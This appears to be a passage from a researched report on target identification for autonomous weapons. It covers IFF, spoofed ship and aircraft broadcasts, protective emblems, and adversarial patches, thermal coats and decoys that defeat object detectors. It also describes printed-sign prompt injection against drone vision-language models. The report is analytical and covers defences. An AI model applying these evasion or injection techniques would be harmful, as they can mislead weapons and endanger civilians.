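4. Display. If the two match, the radar screen marks the aircraft as a friend. If they don't, or if no answer arrives, the aircraft stays unidentified.

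Civil air traffic control uses the same technique on the same pair of frequencies. A ground radar sends a query, and the aircraft replies with its identity and altitude. In the older civil system, every aircraft in range replied to every query, and replies from neighbouring planes could overlap and become unreadable. The newer Mode S system gives each aircraft a permanent address so that the radar can query them one at a time. Both systems were designed to prevent collisions, not to detect false identities. Neither encrypts its codes, and any aircraft with suitable equipment can transmit another aircraft's code.

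### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

Western air forces have used two encrypted military modes. Mode 4 dates from the 1960s, and NATO replaced it with Mode 5.

| | Civil codes | Mode 4 | Mode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against forgery | None | Encrypted, with a code that changed once a day | Encrypted, with codes that change every few seconds |
| What a reply contains | Identity and altitude, and in some versions position | Only the correct answer | The correct answer, plus identity and position |
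| Status | In use worldwide | NATO ended certification on 30 June 2020 | NATO's only standard military mode |

Encryption makes a reply hard to forge because the friendly transponder and the challenger share a secret key, and an enemy without it cannot work out the right answer. To counter replay, in which an enemy records a genuine reply and transmits it later, Mode 5 equipment calculates its codes partly from the time of day, so a recording is out of date within seconds. Changing codes this often also limits the damage from a stolen code, which under Mode 4 could have stayed useful until the next day.

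The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, reported in late 2005 that the US National Security Agency had delayed certifying the cryptographic computers because it considered the basic Mode 5 reply vulnerable to spoofing. According to DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, engineers had an approved solution by then but had not tested it. The system had also generated false targets in early trials.

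Even a perfect code proves only that a working transponder with current keys sent the reply. If an enemy captured such a transponder before anyone changed the keys, it would keep identifying the enemy as a friend, and a weapon that relied on it would make a false protected error. Capturing a working transponder with current keys is much harder than putting on a white coat, so a valid reply is strong evidence of a friend.

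### What silence means

The name of the system promises more than it can deliver. IFF can positively identify only friends, as Asia Times points out in an article on the change to Mode 5. An aircraft that does not answer may be silent for any of these reasons:

- Its transponder is broken. FlightGlobal reports that an undetected IFF failure was a major factor when an American missile battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003.
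- It has the wrong code. Someone may have loaded an old key, or the aircraft may belong to an ally that never bought Mode 5. India and South Africa were still using Mode 4 in 2022, and a Mode 4 set cannot answer a Mode 5 challenge.
- The crew has switched it off or put it on standby, perhaps to avoid giving away the aircraft's position.
- It is a civilian aircraft, which has no military keys.
- It is an enemy.

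With Mode 5, a weapon system can send a special challenge called a lethal interrogation just before firing, which triggers a reply even if the crew has put the transponder on standby. This doesn't help if the transponder is broken or has the wrong key, or if the aircraft is an airliner, which has no Mode 5 transponder.

Identification can also fail on the interrogating side. In June 2013 US and allied forces tested Mode 5 off the American east coast, flying 272 sorties with equipment from many manufacturers. Most of the radios worked together, but DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* records that the Navy's Aegis air-defence system could not take part at first because the published instructions for starting its interrogator were wrong. Both Aegis and the Army's Patriot missile system needed to improve their use of the lethal interrogation, the feature meant to prevent fratricide. Some command systems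 could not pass Mode 5 identifications over the forces' shared data link. A retired US Navy captain writes on the blog Station HYPO that some friendly replies got stuck in a cruiser's computer on the night in 2024 when it shot down an American jet.

Suppose that in one day a missile battery challenges 300 friendly military aircraft, 40 airliners and 3 enemy aircraft, and that IFF fails on one friendly flight in a hundred. Forty-six aircraft will give no valid Mode 5 reply: 3 friendly aircraft, 40 airliners and 3 enemies. A battery that fired at all of them would be wrong 43 times out of 46. Checking for civil codes helps because the airliners will reply with them. If the failed transponders send nothing in any mode, that leaves six silent aircraft, half of them friendly. But an enemy pilot who transmits a civil code will be grouped with the airliners instead of those six.

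An autonomous weapon can safely use IFF as a veto. A valid reply stops the attack, while silence leaves the target unidentified until other evidence identifies it. DOT&E describes a similar goal for crewed systems, which would combine IFF with other techniques to identify friends, enemies and neutrals. But a crew with a missile coming at it may have no other evidence and only seconds to look for some, and is then tempted to assume that a target that doesn't reply is hostile.

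Civilians and enemy fighters on the ground have no transponder to reply with, so IFF protects only people on the attacker's own side who carry one.

### Ships and aircraft that announce themselves

Civilian ships and aircraft broadcast their identity without needing a radio query first. An aircraft with ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast) regularly transmits its identity, its altitude and the position given by its satellite navigation receiver. Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which transmits a ship's name, identification number, position, course and speed. International rules require larger ships to carry AIS, but fishing boats and other small craft often don't have it.

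The standard messages in both systems carry no proof of who sent them, because the systems are meant to let any ship or aircraft read the messages of any other with affordable equipment and no prior arrangement. To authenticate the messages, governments would have to issue keys to operators in every country and upgrade equipment on vessels and aircraft that stay in service for decades.

A false position can get into these broadcasts in several ways. A crew can falsify its own ship's data. An outsider can transmit messages that appear to come from a ship that is somewhere else or doesn't exist. Someone can also interfere with satellite navigation, so that a transmitter nobody has tampered with broadcasts a false position that the ship's own crew may believe.

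The first and last kinds both occurred in 2025. The tanker *Skipper*, which US forces seized on 10 December, had been broadcasting positions off Guyana while satellite images showed it at a Venezuelan oil terminal. In June, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, interference around the Strait of Hormuz displaced the reported positions of hundreds of ships a day, and some appeared to be on land.

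The Hormuz cases are harder for a weapon to handle. Checking broadcasts against radar can expose a ship that exists only as a radio message, because it returns no echo. But if radar shows a tanker 60 kilometres from its reported position, the crew may have done nothing wrong, since jamming, possibly by the enemy, can cause a mismatch that looks like deception. A weapon could safely infer only that the broadcast is unreliable, and counting the mismatch as a sign of hostility would be a serious mistake.

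A warship can report its true position while transmitting a merchant ship's name and number. Radar would confirm only that something is at that position. Telling the warship from a merchant ship then depends on the vessel's size and shape, or on someone having watched it leave port.

### Existing signals for medical transports

IFF depends on keeping the codes from the enemy, but the enemy must be able to read a signal that marks a hospital or an ambulance.

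The law of war has had signals of this kind for decades. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Annex I to the Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions* (1996) gives the treaty rules as amended in 1993. Medical aircraft can show a blue light, flashing 60 to 100 times a minute, which no other aircraft may use. Ambulances and hospital ships should show one too, but their light is weaker evidence because other vehicles and vessels may use it unless the warring parties agree to reserve it. Medical transports can announce themselves by radio, in English, giving their position, number, route and timing. They can also carry a radar transponder with a code that the authorities assign and share with all parties. A hospital ship can identify itself to submarines by sending the Morse letters YYY and its call sign through the water.

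Some of these signals would suit an autonomous weapon, because software can match a transponder code or a Morse group much more easily than it can understand a spoken message or pick out a faded red cross on a canvas roof. The annex also recommends black primer under the red paint of the emblem, so that infrared instruments can detect the cross.

Even the simplest signal still has practical problems. Sweden refused to accept the amended rules on lights and radio. Among other objections, it said that blue glass absorbs more heat than the usual colours, so the lamp heats the dome from inside while freezing air chills the outside. It also said that domes had shattered in field experiments.

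Forgery is the larger problem. The annex allows only medical units and transports to use the signals, except for blue lights on vehicles and vessels, but no technical barrier stops others from using them. Once the authorities have given every party a transponder code, any party can transmit it.

The annex also states that its rules "do not in and of themselves establish the right to protection", so an ambulance whose transponder isn't working is still protected, as is a hospital with no red cross on its roof.

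### An emblem for autonomous weapons

In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, most of whom worked at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, proposed a system designed for autonomous weapons. They argued that the operator of a long-range weapon may have no chance to notice a red cross at the point of impact, so the weapon itself has to detect that the target is protected.

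One proposal for a fixed site such as a hospital combines several signals. The hospital transmits a radar signal. The weapon receives it, locates its source, and checks a database for a protected site registered there. If there is one, the weapon sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital. Once the tag replies, the weapon breaks off the attack and leaves the area.

The combination is harder to fake than any one signal, because an enemy who copied the radar transmission would still need an entry in the database. But the weapon needs a working data link at the moment of attack, and armies want autonomous weapons partly for places where the enemy has jammed the links. Hinck and colleagues suggest bringing in a human for unclear cases, but that also needs a link.

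Querying the tag also alerts the hospital, and anyone else listening, that a weapon is on its way. An army would dislike that even if it fully intended to spare hospitals, because it would send the same query near targets it meant to attack.

Wounded soldiers and medics on the move cannot carry radar transmitters. For them, Hinck and colleagues consider reversing the logic of IFF, which treats a missing reply as a sign of an enemy. Every manufacturer in the world would put a radio tag in every portable firearm, armies would fit tags to the weapons they already own, and an autonomous weapon would treat anyone without a tag as protected.

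This errs toward not attacking, which is the kind of error the law favors, since a farmer with no equipment would be safe. But the scheme is very easy to defeat. A fighter could avoid detection by removing the tag from a rifle, and every army would have a reason to do so before its enemy did. Tags would also wrongly identify as targets a guard with a registered rifle or a soldier surrendering with a weapon still slung on one shoulder. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme depends on all nations being willing to take part. It is hard to see why a state that expected to lose soldiers because of it would agree.

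The revised version, *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024), discusses encryption and authentication as ways to counter misuse. Secret codes alone would not be enough, because the enemy must be able to check the signal without being able to produce it.

### The Red Cross digital emblem

Digital signatures meet that requirement. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Signing a message requires the private key, but anyone can use the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message since.

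The ICRC is developing an emblem on this basis to protect hospitals and aid organisations from cyberattack. According to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the ICRC settled on a design called ADEM, the Authentic Digital Emblem, after nearly four years of consultations. A hospital would publish a signed statement that a particular server is protected, and a state or another competent authority would vouch for the hospital's right to issue it. An attacker's software would look up the statement and check the signatures before doing any damage.

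The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working out the details. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a draft from June, sets out what such a system needs. The most unusual requirement is that a target must not be able to detect the check. Armed forces will look for emblems only if they are confident that this will not warn the target, and a hospital's administrators could otherwise use the emblem to learn when someone was checking it. A painted red cross has the same property, since people can look at it without alerting anyone.

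The draft also requires that organisations be able to remove their emblems when displaying them seems more dangerous than hiding. No central body may control who uses emblems. D'Cunha and Vignati, two advisers at the ICRC, explain that this follows the practice for physical emblems, which each side's competent authorities already regulate. The drawback is that an attacker must decide whether to trust an authority that may belong to the enemy.

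For now the emblem would be of little use to a drone, because the IETF working group's current charter requires emblems to identify what they mark by an internet domain name, which servers normally have but ambulances do not. Fainchtein and colleagues mention that later standards could tie an emblem to a physical object, for example through an attached short-range radio chip. They also list a possible emblem for civilian flights, which would give the aircraft's tail number, route and current location and state that it carries no military cargo. Unlike an ordinary ADS-B message, a signed one would at least show who made these claims.

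The project is still some way from use. On 9 July 2026 the ICRC presented a prototype in Geneva, developed with the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Several national Red Cross societies have tested it, but Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026) reports that further testing and refinement will take several years and that nobody yet knows the cost. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) says it is also undecided who would certify that an organisation is humanitarian. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, opened its own study in December 2025, and its work programme for *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* sets a target date of January 2028.

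Diplomatic support is broad but has not produced any law. In October 2024 an international conference of the parties to the Geneva Conventions and the Red Cross movement encouraged the ICRC to continue its consultations. To give the digital emblem legal force, states could amend the same annex that defines the blue light, or negotiate a new protocol to the Conventions, which would take longer. Swissinfo quotes Laurent Gisel of the ICRC as saying that this step matters because the existing rules on emblems, including the duty of states to suppress misuse, would then apply in full to the digital one.

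### What a signature can prove

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key issued the emblem and that nobody has changed it. If an authority has vouched for the key, the signature also shows who takes responsibility for the claim. This is an improvement on a painted cross, which anyone can produce.

An attacker who finds a genuine digital emblem cannot be sure that it belongs to the target. In *Oblivious Digital Tokens*, Liskij, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe how a dishonest network administrator could defeat the digital emblem system ADEM without forging anything. The administrator could give a military computer the internet address of a protected hospital server, or route the military computer's traffic through that server. Either way, the attacker would find a genuine emblem and wrongly conclude that the military computer was protected.

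Their remedy is a sealed section of the hospital computer's processor, which the administrator cannot tamper with. It adds evidence to each outgoing secure connection about whether the program making the connection is running on the protected machine itself. This took about 144 milliseconds per connection in their prototype. The attacker can use this method only after breaking into the computer, because only a program inside the machine can establish which machine it is. The method also fails if someone extracts the keys from the sealed section, as researchers have done with such hardware before.

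A physical emblem would face the same problem in a simpler form, since someone could unscrew a transmitter that sends signed messages from an ambulance and bolt it to an ammunition truck. If each message included the time and the transmitter's position, receivers could detect a recording played elsewhere, but not a transmitter mounted on the wrong vehicle.

A signature cannot show that the bearer honours the emblem, either. If soldiers load ammunition into a real ambulance with a properly issued transmitter, every check will succeed, because the signal is genuine even though the vehicle is being misused. Cryptographic checks also cannot settle whether such a convoy commits perfidy, which is a legal question. Finding the ammunition takes an inspection, an informant or a camera in the right place. The signature is useful mainly afterwards, because it identifies the authority that has to explain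 how its emblem came to be there.

Some attackers may also ignore a valid emblem or fail to check for it. Hinck and colleagues cite the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which US aircraft struck in 2015 although the parties had received its GPS coordinates. An autonomous weapon could do better if its designers made a valid emblem block an attack automatically, so that a tired crew could not overlook it. But the same rule would reliably protect an enemy who misused an emblem, and an army that had lost people that way would want an override.

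Liskij and colleagues note that a failed emblem check does not make a device unprotected, because someone may have tampered with the emblem or its transmission. On a battlefield, jamming would also make the check fail. If a weapon spared only ambulances with a valid signal, jamming by either side could expose every ambulance in the area to attack at once.

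## Image recognition and how it is deceived

Few people or vehicles on a battlefield carry a transmitter that proves what they are, so an autonomous weapon often has to recognise them from camera images. Software can do this very accurately on ordinary pictures, but a printed pattern that looks like meaningless blotches to a person can make the software miss someone in plain view.

### From pixels to a labelled box

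A digital picture is a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. An object detector is a program that turns those numbers into a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" or "truck" and a confidence score. Its core is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train the network on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn and labelled the boxes. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from the human labels, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

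*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time, produces its boxes. The network divides the picture into a coarse grid and makes five predictions in each cell. Each prediction contains the position and size of a box, an objectness score for whether the box contains any object, and a class score for every label the detector can assign. A box with an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" score of 0.8 has a combined score of 0.72. The software keeps only the boxes that score above a threshold, so it would keep this one if the threshold were 0.7.

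A score of 0.72 applies only to the label "person", so it doesn't mean there is a 72% chance that the person is a combatant. Engineers could add a "soldier" label by training the system on photographs of people in uniform, but the score would then measure how much someone resembles those photographs, and clothing is unreliable evidence of legal status.

The detector's score may not even be a reliable probability that its label is correct. To check, engineers can collect all the boxes with scores near 0.7 and count how many contain a person. If about 70% do, the scores are well calibrated, at least for pictures like those checked. Calibration can fail with a different camera, season or landscape. A detector trained on pictures in which half the people were soldiers will also tend to give "soldier" scores that are too high in a village with hardly any soldiers.

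Tests of image detectors rarely cover deception. Thys and colleagues point out that a typical set of test pictures contains none designed to mislead the detector.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The standard definition is a small optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

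Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, f is the model and L is the loss. The attacker looks for the change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that makes the loss as large as possible. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, no pixel may change by more than 5% of the full range, and people often don't notice a change that small. The attack doesn't alter the model's weights, which training adjusts to reduce the loss.

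An untargeted attack only makes the model choose a wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong label and looks for the change to the image that makes the model most confident in it. An untargeted attack is enough to stop software from recognising a tank, but making it mistake a bus for a tank takes a targeted one.

Having a copy of the model, which researchers call white-box access, makes an attack easiest to calculate. An enemy will rarely have the exact software inside a weapon, so it would usually have to develop the attack on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the weapon's model.

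An enemy also can't normally edit the pictures inside a drone's computer, and has to change the object in front of the camera instead. That change must keep working as the angle, distance and light vary. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, achieved this by optimising over many simulated views at once:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\right]$$

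In this formula, x′ is the pattern on the object's surface, and each t is a random combination of viewpoint, lighting and camera noise from a chosen range, T. The best pattern gives the target label the highest average log-probability across those views. The team also penalised patterns that looked too different from the original.

They tried the method on a 3D-printed turtle, with "rifle" as the target label, and photographed it 100 times from different angles. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and labelled it a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to look like an espresso to the classifier fooled it in 59 of 100 photographs. The classifier had recognised both objects every time when they lacked the added patterns. The team picked the target labels at random, so "rifle" was not chosen for being easy.

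In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) apply to war both this result and an earlier digital experiment in which an image-recognition system labelled altered pictures of school buses as ostriches. They argue that an enemy could use such tricks to make an autonomous weapon violate the principle of distinction. They add that no human operator would make these particular mistakes, and they see this as a reason to keep a person in control as a fail-safe.

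The turtle showed that a targeted physical attack is possible, but under easy conditions. The team had white-box access to the model, which only had to name the main object in a photograph rather than find a small one in a landscape.

### Hiding people

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that covers only part of a scene. Its area is limited, but the attacker can change the colours inside it as much as necessary, even if the change is easy to see.

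Thys and colleagues designed a patch about 40 centimetres square that a person could hold in front of their body. When they digitally pasted it onto photographs of pedestrians, the object detector YOLOv2 found 26% of the people it had detected without a patch. With a patch of random noise, it still found 87%, so most of the effect came from the design and not from covering part of the body. They also filmed people holding a printed copy, which seemed to work well when held in the right place, but they did not count the results. The patch transferred poorly to detectors with a very different structure.

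Later patches transfer better, but many still work best at very short range. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports the strongest physical results at 1 to 1.5 metres with the person facing the camera. Those conditions are realistic for a doorway camera but not for most drones.

Insulation changes how a person appears to a thermal camera, while printed colours have little effect. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) hid pieces of insulating material inside coats that look ordinary to the eye but show a pattern of dark shapes on a thermal image. They filmed volunteers in three kinds of coat turning on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera, then measured how often the YOLOv9 detector missed the wearer in 6,000 images.

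| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 7% | 8% |
| Insulation in random places | 27% | 23% |
| Insulation in an optimised pattern | 80% | 77% |

This is one of the stronger physical results, and the coat worked nearly as well outdoors as indoors. But the team had optimised it with full access to YOLOv9, and it was only partly effective against other detectors. It hid the wearer from YOLOv8, a related detector, in 50% of images and from DINO, a more different one, in 19%. A coat optimised against several detectors at once hid the wearer from YOLOv8 in 68% of images and from DINO in 57%.

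Success also fell quickly beyond 8 metres, and by about 20 percentage points when wearers crossed their arms. In weather above 30°C, the insulation is nearly as warm as the body, so the pattern fades. Eight metres is very close for a drone, but the limit probably depends on how many pixels the person fills, so a long lens could make the pattern effective from farther away.

Another infrared study, *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), reports that cold patches succeeded in 92.59% of its physical tests. Its digital tests covered nine pedestrian detectors.

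### Vehicles seen from above

Patches have a much weaker record against aerial cameras. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first added patches digitally to existing aerial images. The larger patches cut one detector's average precision, an accuracy score between 0 and 1, from 0.71 to 0.02. The team then printed patches up to 1.2 metres square and placed them on the roof of a Jeep in the Californian desert and along its route, while a drone filmed, mostly from about 120 metres up. They could not find any frame in which a patch worked as intended.

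Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the change of scale was the main problem. One patch was designed on satellite pictures, where it covered the equivalent of 48 metres across on the ground, about 40 times the width of the printed sheet. In a further digital test, shrinking a patch by about a tenth removed its effect. But the team had optimised only one of its patches to work at different sizes, so an attacker who did this for every patch might have had more success.

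*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports more worrying outdoor results with full-size cars, filmed from about 40 metres above a street and 60 metres above a car park. In the street, printed roof patches reduced the detector's average objectness score (its confidence that an object is present) to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. In the car park, the score fell to between 21% and 75%. These numbers don't show how often the detector missed the car, because that depends on the score required to count as a detection. The paper's results table also cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the outdoor measurements may not be new.

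A comparison of patch positions shows why success in digital tests is a poor guide to performance outdoors. In the digital tests, patches on the ground around the car lowered the objectness score the most. Outdoors, they did worse than roof patches, possibly because small placement errors and changes in viewpoint shifted the pattern relative to the car.

Height may explain some of the difference between the two outdoor tests. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated roof decals using only colours that their printer could reproduce. A decal succeeded against a model that outlines vehicles on 69% of vehicles from 19 to 30 metres up, but on only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. At greater heights each pixel covers more of the roof, which blurs the fine detail of the pattern.

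In the same study, attacks worked more often when the attacker knew the exact picture in advance. A printable pattern fitted to one particular image succeeded in all 24 cases tested, while a single pattern meant to work on every vehicle and from every view succeeded in 42% of them. A real attacker would need the second kind of pattern, since nobody knows exactly which frame the drone will capture.

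Shrestha and colleagues then stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that imitated a drone's view. None of the 21 relevant attempts fooled the detector. With so few attempts, the decals' true success rate could be as high as 13%, which is about what the simulation had predicted for similar views. Photographs of models indoors and on a driveway also can't show how well the decals would work on a full-size truck outdoors.

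Many other physical tests are similarly limited. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100% success, but on only a few pictures of an 18-centimetre model car in front of projected backgrounds. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used simulated cars and 1:24 scale models. Some researchers have military uses in mind. *VFACamou* (2026) presents wearable camouflage meant to hide soldiers from drone software and human observers. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) develops patterns that resemble standard military camouflage, but expressly does not claim that they would hide anyone in practice.

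### Models that read signs

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Researchers have begun using such models on drones, for example to track an object that an operator has described in words. This flexibility makes the models attractive, but it also gives an enemy a new way to mislead them.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026), a study from the French defence company Thales, reports altering a picture of a tank so that a model described it as an ambulance, though the picture looked the same to a person. The researchers measured success on 1,000 pairs of unrelated everyday pictures, trying to make each of four small, openly available models describe the first picture as though it were the second. With the smallest change they tested, they succeeded in between 2% and 41% of cases, depending on the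 model. Making the description wrong in any way worked at least 93% of the time on every model.

These attacks were all digital. Zini and colleagues had white-box access to the part of each model that processes pictures, and they could alter every pixel. An enemy could do the same to a weapon only by getting into its image feed. Hartnett and colleagues doubt that an intruder with such access would bother with subtle changes when more destructive options were available.

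Printed signs can mislead vision-language models even when the attacker doesn't know the models' inner workings. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) optimised the wording and appearance of signs to mislead vehicles and drones that use these models. They did know the general instructions that the operators had given the models. The signs succeeded up to 95.5% of the time against an aerial tracking system and 72.8% in a simulation of emergency drone landings. In physical tests with a small robotic vehicle, success reached at least 87%. The signs' appearance also mattered. A driving model correctly ignored a sign saying "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing, but obeyed it after the team changed the colours. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a printed-text attack that doesn't even require knowing the model's task.

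If a weapon used such a model to classify vehicles, the word "ambulance" on a truck could affect the result. Designers could train the model to ignore all writing, but it would lose a useful cue for recognising real ambulances.

### Decoys and paint

Armies have cheaper ways to deceive a camera than adversarial patches. An inflatable tank can make a detector register a tank where there is none, and paint can make an army truck look like a delivery van. Hartnett and colleagues note that low-cost decoys and camouflage already exist, so an adversarial patch is interesting mainly if it works better.

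An inflatable tank has several advantages over a patch. Its makers don't need to know anything about the detector, because any software that has learned the outline of a tank should respond to it. The outline is also recognizable at distances where the details of a printed pattern would blur. And a good decoy can deceive a human who checks the image, whereas a tank with a strange pattern on its roof still looks like a tank. But an inflatable is cold, so it needs a heater to look real on a thermal camera, and it doesn't drive, which will look suspicious if the weapon watches for long enough.

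None of the patch experiments above included an inflatable decoy, but several compared their patches with an ordinary object or a random pattern, which gives some idea of how much machine learning adds. In Woo and Lee's digital test, an optimised roof patch cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 6%. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%, almost three quarters as large a drop. Shrestha and colleagues found that putting any object of the same size on the vehicle accounted for between half and nine tenths of their decals' raw success against detectors. A plain, unoptimised marking caused one text-guided model to miss about a third of the vehicles it would otherwise have found.

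The optimised pattern matters much more for hiding people at close range than for hiding trucks from a drone. The optimised coat hid volunteers from a thermal detector roughly four fifths of the time, compared with about a quarter for random insulation. For trucks, netting and paint are probably still the better investment.

### Making a civilian look hostile

Nearly all of these experiments test ways to hide. A fighter who hides successfully causes a false protected error. To cause a false hostile error, an enemy has to make the software detect something military that isn't there.

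There is less evidence that civilians or civilian vehicles can be made to look military. The turtle is the best physical example, but it was a small object photographed for a classifier. Hartnett and colleagues' patches produced many false detections in digital pictures, but none on the patches themselves in the drone footage. Zini and colleagues' results suggest that making a system give a particular wrong answer is much harder than making it give any wrong answer. None of the outdoor tests described here made a civilian or a civilian vehicle look military.

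An enemy who wanted a weapon to strike civilians would have simpler options, such as leaving a dummy artillery piece beside a farmhouse. The enemy's aim could be to get the attacker blamed for the deaths, which raises a question of liability as well as engineering.

Hiding can still harm civilians if it conceals the cues that protect them. Suppose a weapon attacks military trucks but holds fire when its software detects a red cross. A pattern that made the detector miss the cross would turn a military ambulance into a target. Similarly, a weapon that counts bystanders before attacking a vehicle may fire if it can't detect them. This could happen without any enemy action, since the detector in the thermal experiment missed people in ordinary coats in 7% to 8% of images, from no more than 7 metres away.

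### Training against attacks

The most direct defence is adversarial training. Engineers generate attacks on their own detector, add them to the training images with the correct labels, and repeat this as the detector improves. *PBCAT* (2025) applies this method to attacks that someone could physically make, such as patches and patterned clothing.

Adversarial training does not guarantee protection against new patterns. *IPG* (2025) warns that a detector may become robust only to patches like those in its training data, which tend to have particular shapes and positions. An enemy can use patches with other shapes or positions, much as a voice cloner can use a generator that was not in a fake-speech detector's training data.

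Another approach is to find the patch in a picture and blank it out before the detector runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared such methods on printed patches, using 30 kinds of patch and 540 frames taken from 3, 6 and 9 metres away. Defences that had done well in digital tests generally worked on printed patches too. One of the exceptions, PAD, removed the patches but also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. In a weapon that checks for bystanders, PAD could erase a civilian from the picture.

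### What a certificate guarantees

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof instead of a test against known attacks. One common method relies on masks:

1. Engineers assume a maximum size for the patch.
2. The software makes many copies of the picture and covers a different area in each, so that at least one mask must hide the whole patch wherever it is.
3. It classifies every copy and compares the labels.

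Suppose that without a patch every masked copy of a picture gets the right label. If an enemy adds a patch, the copy in which the mask covers it will be unchanged and will still get the right label. Any patch that makes the software mislabel the full picture will therefore make that label disagree with the copy's, which sets off an alarm. The proof doesn't depend on what the patch looks like.

The guarantee covers only pictures that pass the initial test. Earlier versions could not certify a picture if the software gave its masked copies different labels or misclassified the original. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to many such pictures.

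Some certified defences guarantee the correct label, which is harder than guaranteeing an alarm. A well-known example, PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), labelled 83.9% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. For 62.1% of all the pictures, it guaranteed the correct label even if an attacker added one square patch covering up to 2% of the picture.

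Those assumptions could easily fail for a weapon. The roof patches in Woo and Lee's study covered about one square metre, roughly an eighth of a car's area seen from above. Once the software zoomed in on the car, such a patch would cover far more than 2% of the image. An enemy could also use several patches, or a patterned coat that covers most of the body. Engineers can assume larger patches, but the masks then hide more of the object and the software can certify fewer pictures.

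Researchers usually certify clean pictures whose correct labels they know, but a weapon in flight receives pictures that may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (October 2026) addresses certification in that situation.

Even a perfect certificate against patches would not help with decoys such as inflatable tanks, which deceive without using a patch. An alarm also doesn't settle whether the weapon should fire. If the weapon attacks anyway, the alarm has no effect, but if it always holds fire, soldiers can protect their tanks by covering them with patches that set off the alarm.

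### Adding more sensors

Designers can also combine an ordinary camera with a thermal camera, radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. An enemy then has to fake several physical properties at once to deceive the weapon. Paint doesn't change a vehicle's heat, for example, and an inflatable tank without a heater should look wrong on a thermal image.

Combining sensors makes deception harder but not impossible. Zhu and colleagues list several attacks that fool visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time, including clothing made with a special film. They also cite an object that, when placed on a car's roof, hid the car from a lidar detector. No combination of sensors has a guarantee like the one for masks, because how well it works depends on what an enemy can build.

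The software also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. If an attack requires every sensor to report a tank, an enemy can protect a real tank by deceiving just one sensor. If one sensor's report is enough, a civilian vehicle is in danger whenever any sensor misidentifies it as a tank.

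## What friendly-fire investigations show about identification

Armed forces also attack the wrong target when nobody is trying to deceive them. The best evidence of how this happens comes from friendly fire. A force that has shot at its own side usually investigates, and the investigators can compare what the crew saw on its screens with what was there. Most of the victims wanted the shooter to recognise them, and many carried equipment for that purpose.

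### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its software classifies the objects its radar tracks, and a crew decides whether to launch a missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews were not generally tasked with shooting down aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles aimed at their radar.

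On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the pilot had just begun to descend when a symbol on a Patriot battery's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

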